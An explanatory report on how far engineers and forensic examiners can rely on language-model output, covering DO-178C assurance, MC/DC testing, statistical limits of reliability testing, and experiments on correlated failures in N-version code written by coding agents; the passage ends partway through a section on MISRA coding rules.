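# Reliability of language-model outputs in safety-critical engineering and forensic work

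## What aviation and forensic science require before work is relied on

Language models are AI systems that produce text or code in response to a written request. Engineers use them to write software, tests and safety analyses, and forensic examiners use them to sort digital evidence and draft reports. Some of this engineering is safety-critical, meaning a failure can cause death, injury or major damage. A mistake in the forensic work can help convict the wrong person. Both professions worked out how much checking such work needs long before language models existed. Assurance is the general term for the evidence and argument that justify confidence in work before anyone relies on it.

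Suppose an engineer at an aircraft supplier asks a model for a function that controls the ground spoilers, the panels on top of a wing that reduce its lift after landing. The spoilers should rise if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or the automatic mode is armed. The model returns a dozen lines of tidy code within seconds. Suppose also that an examiner in a police laboratory has extracted 40,000 messages from a seized phone and asks a model what the owner arranged in the week before a stabbing. The model returns a page of clear prose with names, places and times. Neither the engineer nor the examiner can tell from the output's appearance whether it is correct.

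### How a model produces its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. A setting called temperature controls how often the procedure picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same request should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends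 on how busy the server is and can change the order of addition, so other users' requests can affect the rounding in an engineer's request.

Most of these shifts change nothing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of processor and found that the effect was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where more than one continuation was plausible. Once a single token differs, the model continues from a different text, and as *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) points out, one prompt can yield programs with quite different structures. Averages seem to be steadier than single answers. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5 three times on the same test-writing task. The success rate stayed close to 96%, and for 33 of the 43 requirements the number of valid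 test cases never changed, although the test cases could. So a measured error rate can be informative even when nobody can reproduce a particular answer.

The sampling procedure does not check statements against the world, and training can make false statements more likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and grading reward guessing, much as a school exam does. If a right answer scores one mark and a blank scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, then a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is worth 0.1 of a mark on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Developers also train models on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Fluency therefore partly reflects raters' preferences, and a false sentence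 can be as fluent as a true one. In the phone summary, the result would be an unsupported claim (more commonly called a hallucination), meaning a statement that the messages do not support.

### Airborne software under DO-178C

The main software standard for civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. Its European equivalent is ED-12C. The standard is guidance, not law. In its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts the standard as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. A manufacturer that chooses this method must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes the same position in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA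 DO-178* (2017), which allows a manufacturer to use another method if the agency approves it and it ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that satisfy them, and the evidence needed to show that the developer met them. The amount of evidence depends on the software's design assurance level, which runs from A to E. Engineers first assess what would happen if each function of the system failed, and the severity of that failure sets the minimum level for the function's software. Level A covers catastrophic failures, B hazardous, C major, D minor, and E those with no effect on safety. The spoiler function would very probably be level A, because spoilers that rise at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

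Before writing code, engineers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, then refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They record links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, which is called traceability. If a reviewer finds code that doesn't trace back to a requirement, either somebody added behaviour that nobody asked for or somebody failed to write a requirement down. When a language model writes a function, the reviewer has to build these links afterwards, because the model may have added a default value or a special case that wasn't in the request.

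Verification means checking a product against its requirements. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes its purpose as making sure that software performs its intended function completely and correctly, and performs no unintended function. (The tutorial, by engineers from NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA, dates from the previous edition, DO-178B, but the levels and the coverage objectives discussed below carried over.) Verification combines reviews, analyses and tests. One kind of analysis, static analysis, uses automated tools to inspect code without running it. It can find a variable that the program reads before anything has set it, or a sum that may overflow the space set aside for it. Static analysis cannot determine whether the spoilers should rise, so someone has to compare the code with the requirement.

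At the higher levels, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to carry out or confirm much of this checking, because an engineer who has misread a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in the test, which will then pass.

### Four tests for one decision

Testing under DO-178C begins from the requirements. Test cases must cover the high-level requirements at levels A to D and the low-level ones at levels A to C. Hayhurst and colleagues explain why this is not enough. The requirements may leave out behaviour that exists in the code, or state it too coarsely, and tests that come only from requirements cannot show that the code does nothing extra. The developer therefore also measures how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. This is structural coverage, and it gets stricter with the level:

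- Statement coverage, for levels A to C, requires the tests to run every statement at least once.
- Decision coverage, for levels A and B, requires every decision in the program to come out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for level A alone, also requires every condition inside a decision to take both values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome independently.

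The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)". A is true when the aircraft is on the ground, B when the pilot has pulled the lever, and C when the automatic mode is armed. Three conditions allow eight combinations of true and false. The plainest way to show that one condition has an independent effect is to find two tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. Four tests are enough:

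| Test | A: on the ground | B: lever pulled | C: automatic mode armed | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate A because only the aircraft's position differs between them; the lever is pulled and the automatic mode is off in both. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. In its software engineering handbook, NASA recommends MC/DC for the many cases in which testing every combination is impractical.

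Tests 1 and 2 alone satisfy decision coverage, a weaker measure, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. Both tests would still pass if a programmer or a model forgot the automatic mode and wrote "A and B". Test 4 would expose the omission, because the spoilers should rise but would not.

MC/DC can also miss errors, as this example shows. Suppose the brackets in the code are misplaced, so that it reads "(A and B) or C". This version differs from the correct one only when the aircraft is in the air with the automatic mode armed, which is how a crew might set it before landing. The spoilers would then rise in flight. Yet all four tests pass on the faulty code and achieve full MC/DC on it. Replacing test 2 with one in which A and B are false and C is true would catch the error. The new set also satisfies MC/DC, because the new test and test 4 isolate A equally well. A tester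 working from a requirement that the spoilers stay down in flight, whatever the other settings, would have a reason to choose the new set. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against the phrase "MC/DC testing" for a related reason. Coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised the code, but it does not replace deriving the tests from what the software is supposed to do.

The manufacturer, or whoever else applies for approval, is responsible for carrying out the planned activities and producing the evidence. The FAA states this explicitly and may ask to see any of the data behind a claim. If someone later modifies the approved software, the change must be analyzed to determine what the developer has to verify again. If a developer wants to rely on a tool's output without verifying it, the tool is subject to separate rules, known as tool qualification.

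### Evidence from a seized phone

Unlike an engineer, who can throw away a bad function and start again, a forensic examiner works with an object that someone else made and that may change by tomorrow. The examiner's first duty is therefore to preserve it. In England and Wales a statutory code governs the work, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), in force since October 2025. It requires a forensic unit, which may be a laboratory, a police team or a single practitioner, to keep an item in its original form as far as possible so that someone else can examine it independently. If the examination alters or uses up the item, the unit must record its original form in enough detail for an independent practitioner to check the procedures and the validity of the results.

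Extracting data from a phone without changing anything on it is difficult. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes consensus guidance for digital examiners, sets out the practice in *Best Practices for Mobile Device Evidence Collection & Preservation Handling and Acquisition* (version 2.0, August 2025). Examiners can read some storage media through a write blocker, which prevents any change, but none exists for the phone itself because extraction requires communication with the device. The examiner may have to install software on the phone, which leaves traces, and must note this at the time. A phone that restarts can return to its most secure state and put some data out of reach, so the examiner keeps the power on. Radio shielding blocks new messages and remote commands to wipe the memory.

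Examiners usually confirm that two copies of a file match by comparing hashes, short values calculated from the contents. But the data on a running phone keeps changing, and SWGDE cautions that the hashes of two extractions from the same phone may not match. Reproducibility in phone work therefore has to allow for differences between copies. The Forensic Science Regulator requires records clear enough for another practitioner in the field to follow the work and the inferences when the person who did it is unavailable. Each analytical result must be traceable through those records to the written method and its version, the instrument, the software version, the operator and the date.

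The chain of custody is the part of this record that shows who had the phone, when each person took possession, where it was, and how it was finally released or destroyed. SWGDE wants the entries made at the time, with a description of the item, a unique identifier and the full identity of each person who takes it. If there is a gap, the defence can ask who could have altered the phone during that time.

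The Regulator also requires that a unit be able to link any result conclusively to the item it came from, which custody alone does not do. This is the forensic form of traceability. A sentence in the model's summary about a meeting on Tuesday night must therefore be traceable to particular messages, and those messages to a particular extraction of a particular phone. The summary may not contain these links unless someone adds them.

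### Validation, error rates and the examiner

Validating a forensic method means testing it on known samples to show that it is fit for its purpose and how often it errs. The Regulator's *Method validation in digital forensics* adds that the forensic unit must understand and explain the method's limitations, and notes that laboratories need validation for accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A widely used method still needs validation, as does one that relies on off-the-shelf software whose operation affects the results. An ordinary word processor counts as suitable for general use as long as it does not contribute directly to the results.

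Under the statutory code, a unit first records what the users of the results need, including the courts, and turns this into a specification. It assesses how an error could affect a case. It then sets the acceptance criteria, before the experiments start, and tests the method on simulated casework. Someone who took no part in developing the method or running the validation judges the results. If the method fails, the unit may not repair it partway through, because a change to the method makes the validation invalid. It must either abandon the method or amend it and reconsider the study, and it should consider whether retesting on the same samples would just tune the method to them.

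For methods that depend on interpretation, such as comparing handwriting, the Forensic Science Regulator recommends testing on representative samples for which the right answer is already known. For tests with a yes-or-no result, the Regulator's code only cites international guidance that an estimate of false positives and false negatives "may be relevant". But where uncertainty could affect a finding, the code requires the report to explain how.

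The two kinds of error need separate figures. For example, a validation set might contain 1,000 conversations, 100 of which arrange a drug sale. If a method finds 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900, its false-negative rate is 5%, its false-positive rate is 2%, and its overall accuracy is 97.7%. Yet 18 of the 113 conversations it flags, nearly one in six, are innocent. The overall accuracy would give a court false confidence in the flagged conversations. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common drug sales are in the material, so a figure from one kind of phone may not hold for another.

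Validation tests the method, so a particular finding needs its own check. The Regulator pays special attention to critical findings, which are those that weigh heavily in the opinion and that nobody could repeat, or with which another qualified practitioner might disagree. If a finding rests more on the examiner's experience than on objective data, or if a second practitioner's check is the only real quality control, the second practitioner must do the check without seeing the first result. If the two disagree, they record this, and the unit needs a procedure for settling the disagreement or raising it in the report.

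Each forensic unit has a senior accountable individual who is responsible for its compliance and for approving its methods as fit for purpose, even if someone else signs them off. An examiner who appears as an expert witness owes a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the police or whoever else commissioned the work, and must be able to explain the method and reasoning to a layperson. The rules of evidence determine whether a judge will admit the opinion. An examiner who adopts a model's summary has to defend it under questioning as his or her own.

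### Approval before use and judgment after the event

Aviation and forensic science use largely the same safeguards. Both require traceability, from a requirement to code and tests in aviation and from an exhibit to a reported finding in forensic science. Both also call for a second person to check the work. Forensic practice goes further here, because a blind checker does not know the answer being checked, while a code reviewer normally sees the code. The two fields are less alike on responsibility. Under the FAA's circular, the burden falls on the applicant, usually a company, whereas a forensic opinion belongs to a named expert who can be questioned about it.

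Aviation and forensic science differ most in when work is assessed. An aviation authority approves a product before it carries passengers, and the same software then runs on every flight until someone changes it. A court weighs one finding about a past event, and the opposing side has strong reason to challenge it. The contrast is not absolute, since a laboratory should validate its methods before using them, and a fault in a method can force a review of hundreds or even thousands of past results. However, no authority approves the individual finding in advance.

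Once the engineer saves the spoiler function, its text stays the same even if the model might write a different function tomorrow, so others can read it, test it and put it under version control. For the phone summary, by contrast, the model has to be run on new messages in every new case. That makes the model part of the forensic method, and whoever validates the method has to find out how often the model makes mistakes.

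## How much reliability testing and voting can establish

The most direct way to learn how often a program or model fails is to run it many times and count the failures. The count is often zero. For example, an examiner might try the phone-summary method on 200 sample phones and find no errors, or an engineer might run the spoiler function through 200 simulated landings and get the right answer every time. The failure rate could still be above zero, because 200 trials can easily miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand.

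### What a clean run of tests proves

If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, all *n* trials succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 200 trials would all succeed 82% of the time, so 200 successes are little evidence against a rate that low. At a failure rate of 5%, fewer than one in 28,000 sets of 200 trials would be free of failures, so 200 successes practically rule that rate out.

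When a system passes all *n* tests, statisticians usually set the upper limit on its failure rate, *p*, at the value that would produce such a result only 5% of the time. This value solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians then have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, meaning that if it were higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

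| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion |

The bound depends on the trials being independent and representative of real use. The 40,000 messages on one phone share an owner, a circle of friends and their slang, so they amount to far fewer than 40,000 independent trials. The spoiler code with misplaced brackets fails only in the air with the automatic mode armed, so an engineer who simulated only aircraft already on the runway could run a million landings without seeing the failure.

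What a test can establish also depends on what was tested. If a model writes 200 functions and all are correct, the engineer can put an upper bound of 1.5% on the chance that the next function is wrong. This does not bound how often one particular function will fail in service; that requires running the function repeatedly.

### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

The best-known safety figure in civil aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this limit applies to "catastrophic failure conditions" and excludes software faults. A failure condition is something that happens to the aircraft or one of its systems, such as spoilers rising in flight. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software, even at level A. Littlewood and Strigini quote the explanation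 from earlier work on the standard, whose drafters had looked at ways to estimate the probability of errors left after verification and found none they could trust enough.

The figure is not excessive. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a system that just meets it has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

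By the 3/*n* rule, showing through testing that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines the possible ways around this. It uses a somewhat stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

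Measuring how quickly a program improves as developers fix its faults is unlikely to make up for the missing test time. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from one program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the developers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

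Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take a little over a year by Butler and Finelli's calculation. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so their tests can hardly be sped up.

Computers have become far cheaper since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the oracle, the trusted reference that supplies the correct output for each input. If the oracle shares a mistake with the program, even three billion tests will not reveal it.

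### Evidence from outside the tests

Before testing begins, engineers have already reviewed the aircraft software, and the team that developed it may have a good record. Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results. They state how probable they think each failure rate is before testing (the prior), then update those probabilities as results come in. This is the main reply to the argument from test time. Littlewood and Strigini accept it in principle but dispute how much prior knowledge can add.

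They begin with an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so after 1,000 failure-free hours there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. To claim an even chance of surviving a million hours after testing for only 1,000, the observer has to believe more or less the same claim before testing starts.

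A development team's record cannot easily justify such a strong belief. If a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure on the next is therefore one in twelve. Even this figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the resemblance. The problem seems worse for generated code, because a new version of a model is arguably a new method with no record.

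Their 2011 article identifies reviews and proofs as a more useful kind of prior evidence. These are meant to remove every fault, so they bear on the probability that a program is fault-free, and a fault-free program won't fail on any number of flights. Suppose assessors have good grounds for 90% confidence that a program is fault-free, and it then passes 10,000 representative tests. If it does have a fault, a frequent one would probably have appeared in the tests, and a very rare one is unlikely to appear on the next input. The worst case lies in between, at a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Even then, the chance of failure on the next input is only about 4 in a million, compared with 1 in 10,000 for an observer with no prior knowledge. This is a 25-fold improvement, but getting from 1 in 10,000 to one in a billion takes a 100,000-fold improvement.

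Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derived more cautious bounds for failure-free testing, which allow for an assessor's doubts about whether the tests were independent. For systems that contain AI, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that tests alone cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion, and that assessors must also understand the design. Engineers can read the spoiler function but not the model behind the phone summaries, so the phone-summary method depends more on its tests.

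These limits have contributed to a long argument about DO-178. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that the standard's approach amounted to requiring a very low failure probability, finding that nobody could prove it, and certifying the software on some other, insufficient basis. Some readers called this a caricature. Defenders of the standard have since used the same arithmetic to argue that a standard is right not to require a number nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that the profession has missed the chance to collect evidence on how well its recommended practices work. Their position seems stronger, since without such evidence nobody can tell which practices prevent accidents.

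Engineers can also design a system so that its safety depends less on software. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, and relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further safety needed. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

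### Three versions and a vote

Engineers have long protected against hardware failures by installing three of a component and using the majority output. Three copies of the same program would not give this protection, because all three contain the same faults. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, separate teams each write a version from the same specification. All the versions run on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer.

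A vote among three versions goes wrong when at least two of them fail. If each version fails on a given input with probability *p*, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3*p*² when *p* is small. If each fails once in a million inputs, the vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, for a program that runs once a second, this gives a failure probability of about one in 100 million over an hour. They add that without independence, that probability could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

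Engineers can test for independence only by watching for joint failures, which brings back the original problem of failures too rare to observe in testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. The versions would most likely run for 100 years without a joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 in 10 billion hours, which is over 300 times too low.

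Some systems compare two versions of a program and switch to a safe response if they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps. If they disagreed persistently, the system disconnected and the crew had to rely on backup procedures. On Swedish railways in the Gothenburg area, a disagreement turned the signals red. Such a system doesn't need to determine which program is right, but it has no protection when both make the same mistake. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several supposedly independent versions fail on the same input.

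### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote the same program in Pascal and were told not to discuss it. The program decides whether radar points show a threat and whether to launch an interceptor missile. It evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, and produces 241 true-or-false results. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

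The programs were good, with six never failing and an average failure rate of about 0.07%. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. A program with that failure rate still has about a one in seven chance of passing 200 tests, and the rate is within the 1.5% bound that the 3/*n* rule gives after 200 passed tests.

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the versions failed independently. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, and the shared faults appeared in versions from both universities.

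Four of the students compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. With perfect arithmetic this makes no difference, but the program used limited precision, and borderline cases came out wrong. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle is 180 degrees when measured at the middle point but forgot that it is zero when measured at an end point. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge. They believed that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier project had used and corrected.

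Programs whose developers have nothing in common can also fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a separate 10% chance of failing on any hard input, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 10% × 10% of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs, or a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason not to assume independence, even for teams that work separately.

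Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than theory predicts, not that it never works. It recommended delaying the use of N-version programming in systems where failure could kill people until more evidence was available.

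### Coding agents repeat the experiment

The other objection to N-version programming was cost, since three versions cost roughly three times as much as one. Language models have mostly removed this objection for small programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model inside a software harness that lets it edit files and run programs. The researchers used five harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, with 23 models between them, and asked each combination for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. They ran each of the 69 resulting configurations once on the original 1986 specification.

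Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the other 21 never produced the required program, five crashed at once and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference program. Twenty-seven never failed. The mean was 387.44 failures per version, compared with about 700 in 1986. Shape of Code warns against concluding from this that language models outperform human programmers, because later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than the 1986 students.

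Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicts 115.36. The excess was far larger within a single language. The 13 Pascal versions had 419 joint failures, where independence predicts 2.70. Shape of Code's count gives slightly different figures for each language but supports the same conclusion. Failures also overlapped when versions came from different harnesses. Of the 158 such pairs of faulty versions, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from the same harness.

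Most of the trouble came from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many versions calculated the circle through all three, which can be much bigger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Given a limit of 6, the faulty code would report that the points don't fit.

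A less common fault did involve the specification, which leaves open whether to measure an angle directly or through its complement in a full turn. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but differ under the program's limited-precision comparison. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults only partly supports this, since the circle condition is difficult but not ambiguous.

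### How much the vote helped

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single versions to 130.99 for the groups, and 11,844 groups (68%) had no failures. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

If the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged at most about 3 × 387.44² ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.45, failures per million inputs. (This is a calculation from the paper's figures; Ron and colleagues do not report it.) The real groups averaged 131, nearly 300 times as many.

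The improvement looks less general than the averages suggest, because one very bad version accounts for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without that version, the paper's figures give a mean of about 173 failures for single versions, so much of the fall to 131 comes from outvoting one poor program. That is still a benefit, especially if nobody knows in advance which program is the poor one. The worst group had 419 failures.

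Of the 11,844 clean groups, 10,296 contain at least two of the 27 flawless versions, so the correct answer always wins the vote. Voting removed every failure in only 1,548 of the 7,000 groups with at least two faulty members. The other 5,452 failed about 416 times each on average, roughly as often as a typical faulty version on its own. Voting therefore worked well when the faulty version was in a minority but did very little when two members shared the circle mistake.

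The experiment used one specification, and Ron and colleagues point out that a second run could give different counts. Newer models may also avoid the circle mistake, but that would not show whether their remaining mistakes overlap less.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) was a wider study that tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. The models wrote programs in five languages under three styles of prompt, with five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, about 41%, much as the earlier experiments had used an acceptance test. They ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, two-thirds of which were edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

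For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, they would share an average of 4 × 5 ÷ 10 = 2 failures by chance. The overlap was significantly greater than chance would explain for 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases. Some of this must be because some tests are harder than others, which the calculation ignores. The reason hardly matters for a voting system, because a majority of wrong answers wins the vote either way.

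Nogueira and colleagues also measured what they call redundancy effectiveness, the share of the possible gain from voting that a group actually achieves. Suppose single programs are fully correct 88% of the time, and independence would let a vote of three reach 93%. If the vote only reaches 90%, it has gained two points out of a possible five, and its effectiveness is 0.4. In the study, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The effectiveness was 0.43 and 0.44, so adding two more versions barely changed it. Mixing models mattered much more than mixing languages or prompts:

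| Programs in the group | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From two or more models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In two or more languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From two or more styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The choice of models made a large difference. The pair whose failures overlapped least, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But the most reliable pair, at 0.97, did no better than GPT-OSS alone, at 0.98, and no combination beat the best single model. Someone with access to three models may therefore do better to find the best one and use only that. Voting is more useful to someone who can't tell which model is best for the task.

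The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of relying on the overall size of a grid and ignoring how the values were arranged on it. Counting shared failures can therefore understate how much the programs have in common.

The study left out the largest models of its time. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems, which are short and precisely worded, are a best case because real requirements are vaguer and give programmers more chances to misread them in the same way. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which is a hopeful sign for mixing models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

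### When one model checks another

Similar reasoning applies when an engineer asks a second model to check the first. Knight and Leveson describe an old argument for saving effort by writing two versions of a program, running both on many inputs, and accepting the output wherever they agree. Some earlier experiments used this method, so they could not have detected an error that both versions shared.

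The 2026 replication suggests how much such a comparison would catch. Its 48 versions make 777 pairs with at least one faulty version. In 567 of these, the other version is flawless, so every failure would show up as a disagreement. In 121 pairs, about 16%, both versions fail on exactly the same inputs. Since the outputs are only true or false, two programs with the same fault will usually give the same wrong answer, and an engineer comparing them would probably see a million agreements with hundreds of errors among them. Agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of correctness than it appears, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

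Comparing two versions differs somewhat from review, in which the second model reads the first one's answer. A reviewer may catch a mistake it would have made itself, or may accept a plausible one, and neither 2026 study measured either effect. Their results suggest using a different model for the check. Prompts had little effect on failures, so rewording the question for the same model probably changes little.

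Using a different model doesn't fix an unclear input. Suppose the requirement for the spoilers reads "on the ground and lever pulled or automatic mode armed", without showing how the conditions are grouped. Several models might choose the reading that raises the spoilers in flight, and a checking model given the same sentence might well approve it. If the models disagree, the engineer at least learns that the sentence is ambiguous. Similarly, two models could both take a slang word in the phone messages literally and agree that a meeting was arranged when none was.

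Shape of Code suggests that generated code may not need to be as reliable as a compiler's output if vendors can keep their models' mistakes uncorrelated. Neither study found a dependable way to do that. Both could count the shared failures only because the researchers had correct answers from another source to check against. Ron and colleagues had built and tested a reference program, and Nogueira and colleagues used solutions written by people. An engineer can get such answers for the spoilers from the safety requirement, and an examiner can get them from conversations whose meaning is already known.

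## Experiments on code and tests written by language models

Engineers seldom have a trusted reference program to compare generated code with. They more often rely on checks they can run immediately, such as an automated search for forbidden constructs, a set of tests or a simulation. Researchers have tried each of these checks on code from language models and have also asked models to write the tests.

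### The MISRA rules

The best-known rules for C and C++ in critical systems come from MISRA, the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association. Both languages allow statements whose effect varies between processors or is undefined, and the MISRA rules ban or restrict many of them. DO-178C lets developers choose their rules but, as Umer (2025) points out in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, requires them to define and follow a coding standard.

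Suppose a 16-bit number holds the fault flags of 16 sensors, one bit for each. A programmer who wants to ignore the sensor in the leftmost bit might shift all the bits one place to the left and check whether anything remains:

`if ((flags << 1) != 0)`

If only the ignored sensor has a fault, the number is 32,768. On a processor whose standard integer is 16 bits wide, shifting the number left by one bit discards the fault bit and leaves 0. If the standard integer is 32 bits wide, C++ widens the number first, so the shift keeps the fault bit, the result is 65,536, and the program reports a fault. MISRA C++:2008 requires the programmer to convert the result of such a shift back to 16 bits immediately, which gives 0 on both processors. Such differences between processors matter for embedded software, which runs inside devices such as brake controllers, because engineers often write and test it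 on one processor and install it on another.

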